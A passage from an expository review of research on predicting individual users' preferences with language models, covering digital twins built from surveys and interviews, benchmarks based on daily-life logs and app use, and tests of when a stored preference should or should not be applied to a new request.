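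1. A language model proposes the explanations, such as "wants short, practical answers" or "wants several points of view".
2. When the user picks an answer, the model scores all the candidates under each explanation and converts the scores into the probability of the choice the user made.
3. The system multiplies each explanation's weight by that probability, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
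4. It revises or replaces explanations as new evidence arrives.
5. At the end of a conversation, it stores the results with topic labels. If an explanation keeps working across topics, the system gradually applies it more widely.

Suppose two explanations of Ruth's choices start with equal weights. She picks an answer that has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, so the weights become 0.67 and 0.33. The system hasn't ruled out the second explanation, so it can recover if Ruth's choice was a fluke.

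Step 5 addresses the central difficulty of transfer by using evidence to determine whether a preference is general. In one example, the system learned from a conversation about relationships that a user valued self-care, then used this in a conversation about creative habits to suggest small exercises without pressure or guilt.

Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 PRISM users who had each made more than 20 choices. With GPT-5 as the language model, it correctly predicted 61.4% of choices after the first 20 turns, compared with 46.9% to 54.4% for five other methods. They do not report the accuracy expected by chance, which should lie between 25% and 50% because PRISM offered up to four answers to an opening message and two at later turns.

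HyperTrace's 61.4% is higher than the simulated users' 40.1%, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. PRISM-X participants always chose among four models, and GPT-4o had a fixed profile, whereas HyperTrace updated its explanations after each choice. HyperTrace's history could also include earlier turns of the same conversation, so its score reflects both transfer between conversations and learning within one.

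A test on the 20 users with the most conversations comes closer to measuring transfer, because these users changed subject often. The version of the system used in these tests reached 53.0% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the strongest alternative. The same version had scored 58.8% on the original 50 users, so frequent changes of subject probably made prediction harder. Removing the topic labels from the full system lowered its accuracy on the 50 users from 61.4% to 55.7%, which suggests that knowing where a preference came from helps.

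HyperTrace also skipped 49.3% of turns as uninformative, often because they were greetings or because one answer was simply better. When Shen and colleagues made it learn from every turn, accuracy fell to 50.5%. So if Ruth picks the only competent answer out of four, her choice should not count as evidence of her personal taste.

Shen and colleagues did not test HyperTrace with another person's history. One of the five other methods, Hydra, was a small model trained on 1,000 turns from outside the test sample, and it predicted 50.8% of choices. Ryan and colleagues show that training on other people's choices can compete better with personalization when there is more data. They selected PRISM choices on which five automated judges had disagreed, which should favor personalization. Reward models trained on many users' pooled choices predicted 62% to 64% of these choices, compared with 54% to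 58% for three earlier types of personalized reward model.

The pooled models had an advantage because they trained on the full dataset, not just the selected choices. But Ryan and colleagues also gave the pooled models written descriptions of individual users during both training and testing. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points, within the margin of error, and fell for two of the three model sizes.

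## Predicting answers to new questions from surveys and interviews

The PRISM models learned only from ratings of chatbot answers. Surveys and long interviews can record far more about a person and cover more subjects. A digital twin is a language model that uses one real person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. If Ruth filled in a long questionnaire about her personality, finances and reasoning, her twin might have to predict whether she would share a certain news story or apply for a job where an algorithm screens the candidates.

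### Agents built from interviews

In 2024, a team led by Joon Sung Park built agents of this kind from interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for two hours. A language model used the transcript, about 6,500 words long, to predict the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The team divided each agent's accuracy by how consistently the participant answered the same questions two weeks apart. A normalized score of 1 means the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own repeated answers do.

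*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarizes the results. Agents given interviews scored 0.83 on the survey, and those given both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86. Agents given only demographic details scored 0.74, so the two-hour interview added 0.09. The agents scored 0.80 on a Big Five questionnaire but 0.66 on economic games, in which players make decisions about money. The lower score for games is consistent with the weak link that Frey and colleagues found between how people describe themselves and what they choose in tasks.

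It is unclear how much transfer the survey predictions required. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely the interviews matched the test questions. If Ruth told the interviewer what she thinks about gun laws and the survey then asked about them, her agent would only have to repeat what she said.

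### Five hundred questions per person

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, released a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. Their sample consists of 2,058 Americans who completed four rounds of questions. The first three rounds took about two hours in total and contained 500 questions:

- 14 about demographics
- 279 about personality, including anxiety, empathy and attitudes to spending
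- 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge
- 34 about economic preferences, such as patience and aversion to risk
- 48 from 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment
- 40 about whether the person would buy a particular product at a particular price

The researchers withheld the 88 answers about biases and products and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from the other 412. In the fourth round, participants answered the 88 questions again, and their consistency with their earlier answers served as a ceiling for prediction accuracy.

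A prediction on a yes-or-no question scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For other questions, the score depends on the size of the error:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of possible answers

If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83.3%.

The twins averaged 71.72%, and people's repeated answers matched their first ones at 81.72%. The twins therefore reached about 88% of people's own consistency, close to the result for the interview agents (which Toubia and colleagues quote as 85%, not 83%). However, random answers scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of people's own consistency. On a scale that runs from random answers to the ceiling, the twins covered just over half the distance:

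(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 56%

Some of this may come from knowing how people in general respond.

The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects, and some of their errors had little to do with individual records. About 45% of participants, but 4% of their twins, refused a hypothetical vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54.

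### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues, including several of the dataset's creators, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies in 2025. The studies measured 164 outcomes in areas such as politics, privacy, creativity, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Some repeated established experiments, and others used material the model could not have learned from published research. Overall, 1,784 people took part in at least one study.

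Each person's twin answered the same questions. The twins now had all 500 earlier answers, and the main version used GPT-4.1. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only demographic details, and separately with no information about the person.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
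| Model with 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 486 answers beyond demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. But a correlation of 0.197 is weak, equivalent to explaining about 4% of the variation between people. (The model reached 0.080 without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers reflected those differences.)

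Joon Sung Park's team reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that everyone will agree with popular statements. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, which better tests whether a model can predict how one person differs from others.

### High accuracy with low correlation

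Predictions can be accurate without any knowledge of individuals when most people give the same answer. Suppose 100 people say whether an online shop should show delivery fees before checkout. Ninety say yes, and ten, including Ruth, say no.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes | 90% | 0 |
| Ten people chosen at random say no | About 82% | About 0 |
| Ten people say no, five of them correctly identified | 90% | 0.44 |

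Predicting yes for everyone is 90% accurate but always wrong about Ruth. The last prediction identifies half of the people who say no, but it is also wrong about five people who say yes, so it is no more accurate overall.

A system can therefore learn something real about individuals with little or no gain in accuracy, as happened in the new studies. In the clearest case, a question about feeling a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. This case may have required little transfer, since the record already included long questionnaires on anxiety and depression.

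Which measure matters depends on the use. A shop choosing one checkout page for all its customers needs the majority's answer, while an assistant choosing between two laptops for Ruth needs to identify where she differs from the majority.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins misrepresented people:

- **Insufficient individuation:** the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
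- **Stereotyping:** the twins' answers were closer still to those of the model that had only demographic details.
- **Representation bias:** predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- **Ideological bias:** the twins expressed more trust in other people and more favorable views of technology. For example, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the participants were.
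- **Hyper-rationality:** the twins knew facts that people did not know and avoided common errors of reasoning. In some well-known experiments they did show the expected errors, probably because the model had learned the published results.

The evidence for insufficient individuation is weaker than it looks, because good predictions should vary less than the answers they predict. If predictions correlate with people's answers at r, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is r times that of the answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would vary a fifth as much as people's answers. This is because adding variety without knowing who differs lowers accuracy, as the second row of the example above shows. A narrow spread is a serious fault when simulating a population, but not necessarily when predicting individuals' answers.

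The comparison behind the stereotyping claim has a similar problem. Two sets of predictions from the same model will often be closer to each other than to real answers, because real answers also reflect moods, mistakes and circumstances that no record contains. The ideological bias and hyper-rationality are harder to explain this way, because they shift predictions in a consistent direction.

Performance also depended on the subject. Correlations tended to be higher for cognitive questions, for questions about how people deal with technology, and for outcomes related to conflict, helping others or personality. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins appeared to favor the more acceptable answer, so Ruth's twin is especially likely to miss an unpopular opinion or embarrassing habit of hers.

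### Too little information, or poor use of it?

The weak correlations could mean that 500 answers contain little information about how someone will answer new questions, or that language models use those answers badly. To investigate, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on each outcome separately. XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the new question, which the twins never saw. Even with the full records of 650 training participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants.

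This suggests that the record is a large part of the problem. A better method might still do better than 0.29, because weak patterns among 500 answers are hard to find with only 650 people. Many of the outcomes may also be hard to predict from any record, for the reason Epstein gave about single acts.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, found that a more selective use of the record can help. They studied the 40 purchase questions in Twin-2K-500, which ask, for example, whether the person would buy a 30-pack of juice drinks for $9.43. Their system works in three steps:

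1. A language model reads the purchase questions and suggests traits that might affect the decisions.
2. The system finds survey answers that bear on each trait and keeps the trait if those answers improve predictions.
3. It writes rules for when each trait should affect a prediction, and in which direction.

The system learned from 20 people's decisions about 20 products. It kept two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands, which together drew on only seven survey questions. The researchers tested it on 30 other people and the remaining 20 products, comparing its predictions with the answers people had given in the third round and again in the fourth.

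| Information given to GPT-5.4 nano | Accuracy, third round | Accuracy, fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Evidence on the two traits, with rules | 62.3% | 62.6% |

People's two sets of answers agreed 85.0% of the time. Larger models given the full record did not significantly outperform the small model given the selected evidence.

This experiment directly tests whether a general taste such as thrift carries over from a questionnaire to purchases, and the results suggest that it partly does. However, the system derived its rules from other participants' decisions, so a wrong-person control is needed to show how much of the improvement is specific to the individual.

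In the 19 new studies, a summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked roughly as well. But in the original Twin-2K-500 tests, replacing the record with a summary lowered accuracy from 71.72% to 68.02%.

### From one policy topic to another

The personality and reasoning questions in Twin-2K-500 can be only distantly related to the choices a twin has to predict. The link is closer in the HugAgent interviews, where a person's reasoning about one public policy can be used to predict their views on another. But in the belief test described earlier, interviews on other topics hardly improved GPT-4o's performance on average.

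Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict how people would respond to a policy change. For example, participants rated how much they would support surveillance cameras if the operator kept footage for only two days, and then how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

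The table gives average accuracy on both tasks for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, with retained shares calculated from the published figures.

| Model and task | No interview (demographics only) | Stranger's interview, same topic | Own interview, other topic | Own interview, same topic | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 58.49% | 54.45% | 58.56% | 74.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, responses to changes | 39.83% | 39.30% | 44.64% | 63.11% | 21% |
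| Qwen, beliefs | 50.92% | 60.44% | 55.76% | 77.17% | 18% |
| Qwen, responses to changes | 32.12% | 38.16% | 33.13% | 58.96% | 4% |

In every row, a person's own interview on another topic was at least slightly better than no interview, and an interview on the same topic was much better than either. But the smallest advantage of an interview on another topic over no interview was 0.07 points, which is far too small to establish transfer with 54 participants.

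Qwen predicted a person's answers better from a stranger's interview on the same topic, such as zoning, than from the person's own interview on a different topic, such as cameras. GPT-4o showed the opposite, so the result may depend on the model.

The population baseline, which always predicts the most common response to a change, was correct 58.18% of the time. That is well above both cross-domain results and only just below Qwen's accuracy with an interview on the same topic. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the baseline's published average error is too large to be compatible with that accuracy. Lengthening the same-topic interview from five question-and-answer pairs to the full transcript changed accuracy on responses to changes by no more than about a percentage point.

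### Twins from an ordinary household survey

Most companies lack 500 carefully chosen answers from each customer but may have years of miscellaneous records. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether such records are good enough by building twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They gave three open-weight models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had them predict 183 other answers.

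Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590. One version of Qwen 3 was 65% to 66% accurate with no information about the person, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with all the person's answers. Its correlation rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with all the answers, a much larger improvement than in the studies by Peng and colleagues.

The main reason may be that the questions these twins had to answer more closely resembled the ones in their records. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions at random, so both the record and the test contained questions from all ten areas of the survey, including work, health and housing. If Ruth's record gives her occupation and working hours, predicting her income is much easier than predicting her taste in holidays. Many of the questions also concern circumstances rather than preferences.

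These results are therefore closer to in-domain than to cross-domain accuracy. The correlation was 0.590 here and 0.197 in the new studies, which suggests that predictions get much less accurate when the subject changes, but the people, questions and models also differed. Researchers could run a cleaner test on the household data by withholding a whole area, such as health, and predicting its answers from the other nine.

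Kinzinger and Hartmann also tried giving the models the questions with the most varied answers first, since a question that everyone answers alike doesn't help distinguish between people. This worked no better than adding questions at random. Deng and colleagues had more success with a handful of questions because they chose ones relevant to the decision.

### Replacing some of the people in a study

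The twins' averages are not accurate enough to use alone. In the 19 new studies, they differed from people's averages by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only eight people. Researchers might still hope to use twins in place of some participants, even if twins are poor guides to individuals.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined a more careful approach. Suppose a study needs 1,000 participants but finds only 900. The researchers can compare the 900 people with their twins, correct the twins' average error, and then add predictions for people who did not take part. The added predictions make the result more precise only if the twins can tell who will be above or below average. With an unlimited supply of twins, the approximate limit is

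largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between people and their twins within the same version of the experiment. To make up for a missing 10% of participants, ρ² has to exceed 0.10, so ρ has to exceed about 0.316.

Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260. They then simulated a 10% shortfall 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never compensated for the shortfall at the full study size.

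In one experiment, describing the same options as gains or as losses changed people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations. The twins showed a similar effect of 0.94, but their correlation with the individual participants was only 0.003, so they reproduced the average effect but did not predict individual choices. Similarly, GPT-4o's simulated PRISM users ranked the chatbots far more accurately overall than for individuals.

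The median of 0.028 is much lower than the 0.197 from the 19 new studies, partly because the calculation removes differences between versions of an experiment. The 12 experiments also concern biases in judgment, and a personality questionnaire may have little bearing on those. But even predictions with a correlation of 0.197 would replace at most about 4% of participants.

Wang and colleagues added a study that would give the twins a better chance because a person's party is directly relevant: how American Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. Between the older and newer versions, the correlation rose from 0.017 to 0.111 for Llama models and fell from 0.195 to 0.187 for Qwen models. In all three families, the newer model came closer to people's average answers. Even in the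 most favorable calculation, the twins reduced the variance of the estimates by at most 6.9%.

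## Predicting unstated preferences from daily-life logs

A digital twin starts from a person's answers to a researcher's questions. An assistant on Ruth's phone would more often have to start from her behavior, such as when she ate, what she watched and how she got to work. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can infer unstated preferences from such a record. Their benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, was released in November 2026 and covers a wide range of daily life, but a language model invented about half of its events.

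### What the logs added

The 42 participants, most of them in the United States, logged their daily lives in a phone app for 28 to 44 days. The app had 12 kinds of entry, including meals, work, entertainment, shopping, exercise and bedtime, and participants could add photographs and notes about their mood. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions in eight areas: daily routine, food, work and study, leisure, travel, shopping, social life and wellbeing, and a group that spans several areas. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

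A model uses the log to predict which option the participant chose. Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models with increasing amounts of information. Some averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| What the model received | Average of 54 models | Best model (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| No log | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Whole log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
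| Whole log and a persona | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| Whole log, persona and a digest of the survey answers | 61.7% | 73.2% |

The whole log raised average accuracy by 12.4 points. Newer models usually made better use of it than older ones. GPT-5 scored 33.7% without a log, almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, but only 43.4% with one. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception, scoring 39.2% with the whole log, compared with 46.6% for the older Haiku 4.5.

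The digest summarizes the answers that the model has to predict, so the last row does not show what behavior reveals. The digest leaves out the wording of the questions and options and is deliberately vague, which is partly why even GPT-6 Astra got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The persona may also contain traces of the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the digest as the only part that draws on the survey, but the model that wrote the persona was given the survey answers.

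The first 14 days accounted for 10.6 of the 12.4 points. Two weeks may be enough to show most of a person's habits, but the way the researchers made the invented events could also explain this result.

### Removing or keeping one area of life

Zhang and colleagues used two tests to study transfer between areas. The removal test deletes every event that belongs to one area, such as all entertainment entries for leisure, and then scores questions about that area. The keep-only test deletes the other areas instead and scores the same questions. (Entries that fit none of the seven specific areas stay in the log in both tests.)

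The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost in the removal test. The GPT-5 column averages three sizes of the model.

| Area removed and asked about | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 12.8 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Work and study | 6.8 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Shopping | 6.4 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Food | 6.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Travel | 5.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Social life and wellbeing | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
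| Daily routine | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The rest of a person's log can therefore make up for missing entries about waking and sleeping, but not for missing entries about entertainment. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse with the whole log than with its first 14 days, so a shorter log may have helped them and hidden part of the loss. The other two models did not do worse with the whole log, and they also lost the most on leisure and the least on daily routine.

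The result for daily routine may involve little transfer of preferences. Zhang and colleagues explain that other entries already imply when someone gets up and goes to bed. The weather entries, for example, can include the times when a participant left home and returned. If Ruth logs an early breakfast and leaves home soon afterwards, a model can infer that she gets up early without her wake-up entry. This is much easier than inferring her taste in films from her meals, because the same fact appears elsewhere in the log.

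In the keep-only test, leisure events alone raised the GPT-5 models' accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points compared with having no log, the largest gain of any area. Each other area's events also improved accuracy on that area's questions, with gains of more than 10 points each for travel, shopping, and work and study. These are in-domain results, since the events and the questions come from the same area.

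Zhang and colleagues call leisure "the dominant transfer source" and suggest that a new assistant could start with entertainment data. Their two tests do not support this, because both leisure figures concern questions about leisure. The large loss in the removal test shows that the other areas are a poor substitute for leisure events, but it does not show whether leisure events can substitute for the others.

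The removal test measures one kind of transfer, from all the remaining areas together to the missing one. If the whole log helps with leisure questions about as much as leisure events alone do, the other areas supply about 8 of the 20.8 points, a retained share of just under 40%. The published results do not show how well any single area predicts another, such as whether Ruth's entertainment predicts her shopping, because Zhang and colleagues published only the scores for the area they had removed or kept. The models answered all 100 questions, so the keep-only runs could provide this figure for every pair of areas.

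*LUNAR*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), tests evidence from several areas differently, using 12-week app histories of 150 synthetic users that cover clothing, food, housing and mobility. On requests that called for evidence from at least two areas, the model Kimi K2.6 scored 4.14 out of 5 with all the relevant evidence and 3.11 with evidence from one area. However, a language model wrote the scoring criteria from the full set of evidence, so an answer based on only part of it was bound to miss some criteria, even if a real user would not have minded.

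### Events written from the answers

People forget to log things, so Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps in three steps:

1. A language model read the participant's profile, all 100 survey answers, some traits calculated from the log and a sample of photo captions. It wrote the persona and the digest.
2. For each period of up to 14 days, the model planned days around the real entries and added invented events. It also planned which events would contain clues to which preferences.
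3. The model wrote out the events. It could express a preference only through behavior, such as a late dinner or a reordered errand, and could not repeat a survey question.

Suppose Ruth answers in the survey that she would rather pay more than wait. The digest describes her as someone who trades money for time, so the model invents an evening when she takes a taxi instead of waiting for a bus. Another model reads about the taxi and correctly predicts her survey answer. Because the taxi ride was derived from that answer, the prediction only recovers what Ruth had already told the researchers.

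The first 14 days may have worked almost as well as the whole log because the planning step gave them their own set of clues. About 20 questions per person had planned clues, and the researchers had labeled most of these questions very hard. The first 14 days raised accuracy on those very hard questions by about 22 points, roughly twice the average gain across all questions.

Zhang and colleagues also ran four models on the real events alone. The table compares those results with the same models' scores in the main experiment.

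| Model | No log | Whole log, real events only | First 14 days, real and invented | Whole log, real and invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 43.5% | 32.8% |

With only real events in the logs, the three stronger models beat their no-log scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points, which is 20% to 45% of what they gained from the full mixture. Qwen3.5 9B did worse with either version of the logs than with none, so it seems unable to handle the longer logs. The small gains are probably not all noise, but they are a much weaker result than the 12.4-point average suggests.

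Zhang and colleagues conclude that the invented material "densifies behavioural evidence around real anchors rather than creating the signal", noting that removing it lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points when the models also had the persona and digest. But the digest described the person's preferences directly, which made events illustrating those preferences less necessary.

The number of events cannot explain the difference either. Participants' logs averaged about 440 events, roughly 220 of them real. Fourteen days make up a third to a half of a log, or about 140 to 220 events. The 14-day mixture therefore gave the three stronger models no more events than the whole real log did, yet they scored 5 to 10 points higher with it. The invented events may have helped by covering parts of life that people had rarely logged, which would fit the researchers' explanation. Even then, much of the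 information those events added about those parts of life came from the survey.

In another check, a different model, Qwen3.6 Plus, redid the process for 15 participants. Accuracy with the digest changed by at most 4.7 points and the ranking of five models stayed the same, so the benchmark's rankings probably don't depend on one model's writing style. The check does not address the circularity, because the new events also drew on the survey answers.

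Participants reviewed a sample of their own invented events and had to confirm that the assembled log felt like a plausible part of their life. This is a useful check on realism, but a plausible event can still be misleading evidence. Frey and colleagues found that people who described themselves as risk takers were hardly more likely to take risks in experimental tasks. Events written to fit survey answers don't have this mismatch between self-description and behavior, so they remove one of the main difficulties of predicting answers from real behavior.

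The invented events also complicate the removal test. The model that wrote them used a digest covering every area of life, so an invented meal or shopping trip could contain a clue about leisure or sleep. Deleting the entertainment entries would not remove such clues. Zhang and colleagues have not published a version of either transfer test that uses only real events.

### What real logs reveal about one person

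The gain from real events in JARVIS-Bench could be smaller than it looks, because the benchmark has no population baseline. If 40% of participants chose the most popular option on a typical question, always predicting that option would beat all three of the stronger models when they are given only real events. JARVIS-Bench also doesn't test models with another participant's log, so some of the gain might not depend on having the right person's log.

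Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did run that control in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, using only real events. They collected three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also watch livestreams, see advertisements, search and shop. Models predicted actions such as liking a video or buying a product. One measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks an action that happened above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B had an AUC of 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with another user's history.

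Real logs can therefore contain a lot of information specific to one person. But the histories included earlier activity of the same kind the model had to predict, so the result does not show that someone's videos predict their purchases.

Chen and colleagues also traced 180 purchases and similar events back through the users' logs, and 81.8% of the trails crossed more than one part of the platform. In one case, a user searched for the electronics brand Xiaomi, watched videos and a livestream, and made a purchase 12 days after the search. This shows interest in one topic continuing across parts of an app, which is useful to a shop, but it is not evidence that a general taste, such as thrift, carries over to unrelated products.

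### From one app to another

An assistant that acts for Ruth has to turn such inferences into choices. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Its 130 tasks have missing details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can infer some details from a log of 3,051 past events and has to ask a simulated user for others.

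In 35 tasks, the evidence for at least one preference comes from a different app. For example, an agent may have to use ratings in a restaurant review app to make a booking in a reservation app. Both apps are about restaurants, so crossing between apps can involve much less transfer than crossing between areas of life.

Ning and colleagues do not report separate results for these 35 tasks, so the benchmark cannot yet show how well agents transfer preferences between apps. Across all 130 tasks, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got 76.3% of the inferable preferences right. It completed only 47.7% of tasks without error, partly because it often failed to ask for details missing from the log.

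Qwen3.8 27B got about 35% of inferable preferences right without any history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. The full log brought no further improvement. These results are averages, and the pattern could differ in the cross-app tasks, where the useful event may not resemble the request.

All the tasks concern one fictional user, Jordan Avery, so the results cannot show how performance varies between people. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, reviewers edited Jordan's history until the evidence was clear, which doesn't happen with real histories.

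*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) does report transfer separately. Its benchmark tests whether an assistant can fill in missing settings when it uses software on someone's behalf. For instance, if a user has chosen cheap restaurants, compact rental cars and free attractions, the assistant should search for economy flights. The table shows GPT-5's scores out of 100, grouped by how often the right setting had appeared in the user's history, when the current conversation gave no other clues.

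| What GPT-5 received | Several times | Once | Never (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| Passages similar to the request | 32.2 | 39.3 | 17.5 |
| A tested preference summary | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |

Searching for similar passages gave slightly worse transfer than supplying the full history. The last row uses PREFINE, Yoon and colleagues' method. After each session, a language model proposes a description of the user's preferences, and a second step checks it against everything the user has done so far. If the description fails, the model revises it, up to five times. PREFINE almost doubled the transfer score, but transfer remained far harder than reusing a setting the user had chosen before.

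These scores measure whether a model can draw the inference, not whether the inference is true of real people. Yoon and colleagues assembled many of their users from unrelated conversations. They assigned a preference only to users whose choices expressed it in at least two functions, and made sure supporting choices outnumbered opposing ones. The benchmark then counts the setting that matches that preference as correct in a new function. Among the real shoppers in Kang and Lee's study, spending habits often carried over only weakly from one product category to another. A model with a perfect transfer score could still book the wrong flight for Ruth, who might eat cheaply to afford a better seat.

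## When a preference should not be applied to a new task

The benchmark *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can work out which of a user's past preferences applies to a new request. It assumes that the same person wants different things in different contexts.

### One person, two coauthors

CUPID contains 756 histories, each with eight past conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In its main example, a researcher wants help wording papers. For work with Dr. Chen, the researcher wants the text to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed about this before. For work with Dr. Park, who argued for computational methods, the researcher wants the text to embrace them.

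Users in CUPID reveal such preferences only through complaints about the assistant's drafts. If a new request mentions Dr. Chen, the model has to find the earlier conversations about Dr. Chen, work out what the complaints had in common, and ignore what the same user wanted for Dr. Park.

GPT-4o scores the model's guess by splitting both the guess and the true preference into short checklists. Precision is the share of guessed items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of true items that the guess covers. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall, which is roughly like listing four items and matching two of the three true ones. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

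Much of the difficulty lay in finding the right context. When Kim and colleagues supplied only the conversations that involved the same preference as the new request, Claude's precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. The other models also improved greatly. Kim and colleagues also examined 50 poor guesses from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had used the wrong context in 86% of its poor guesses, and Llama 3.1 405B in 40% of its own. Half of Llama's poor guesses relied on common sense or the wording of the request, without using the history.

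A directly opposing preference in the history lowered scores surprisingly little further. In the published figures, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 39.9% on histories with such a conflict and 42.1% on those without. Models did best, at 47.4%, when the user had changed their mind about the same context. Kim and colleagues found that models rely heavily on the most recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones in these histories.

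Replacing each conversation with a summary raised the weakest model's F1 score by 13 points but slightly lowered Claude's. The gains came mostly from recall, so summaries helped models extract preferences but not choose between contexts.

In every CUPID history, at least one past conversation shares the new request's context and preference, so a model could get a perfect score without transferring a preference between contexts. CUPID does not test what the model should do when the researcher starts working with a third coauthor, which requires transfer. Its users are synthetic, and a language model was instructed to give each of them a pair of conflicting preferences, so the results can't show how often real people's preferences conflict in this way.

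### Knowing, deciding and writing

A simpler test labels each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" for a given request. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, used such labels to find out why models apply preferences they should suppress. Their data came from two benchmarks. *BenchPreS* covers messages to third parties, where social or institutional norms can rule a preference out. For example, Ruth may enjoy jokes from her assistant but not want them in a letter to the tax office. RPEval, from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, covers everyday requests. About 72% of the 3,557 labels were "suppress".

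Jang and colleagues separate three stages:

1. **Knowledge:** the model's internal state contains the information that a preference does or does not apply.
2. **Decision:** the model chooses "apply" or "suppress".
3. **Generation:** the model writes an answer that follows its decision.

To test what the model knew, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct label from the model's internal activations. They trained it on runs in which the model only judged preferences, then tested it on runs in which the model had to write an answer. In the middle and later layers, the classifier's AUC was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 0.5 is guessing. The information was therefore still present when the model was about to write, but the model may not have used it, and the classifier's confidence did not reliably predict whether the model would behave correctly.

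To separate deciding which preferences to apply from writing the answer, Jang and colleagues had each model label the preferences and then answer in the same reply. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers followed wrong labels more often than they ignored correct ones.

The table shows results on BenchPreS. The leak score, from 1 to 10, is GPT-5.4's rating of how strongly an answer reflects preferences it should have left out.

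| Model | Correct "suppress" labels, judging only | Correct "suppress" labels, judging and then answering | Leak score, answering only | Leak score, judging in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 | 2.71 |
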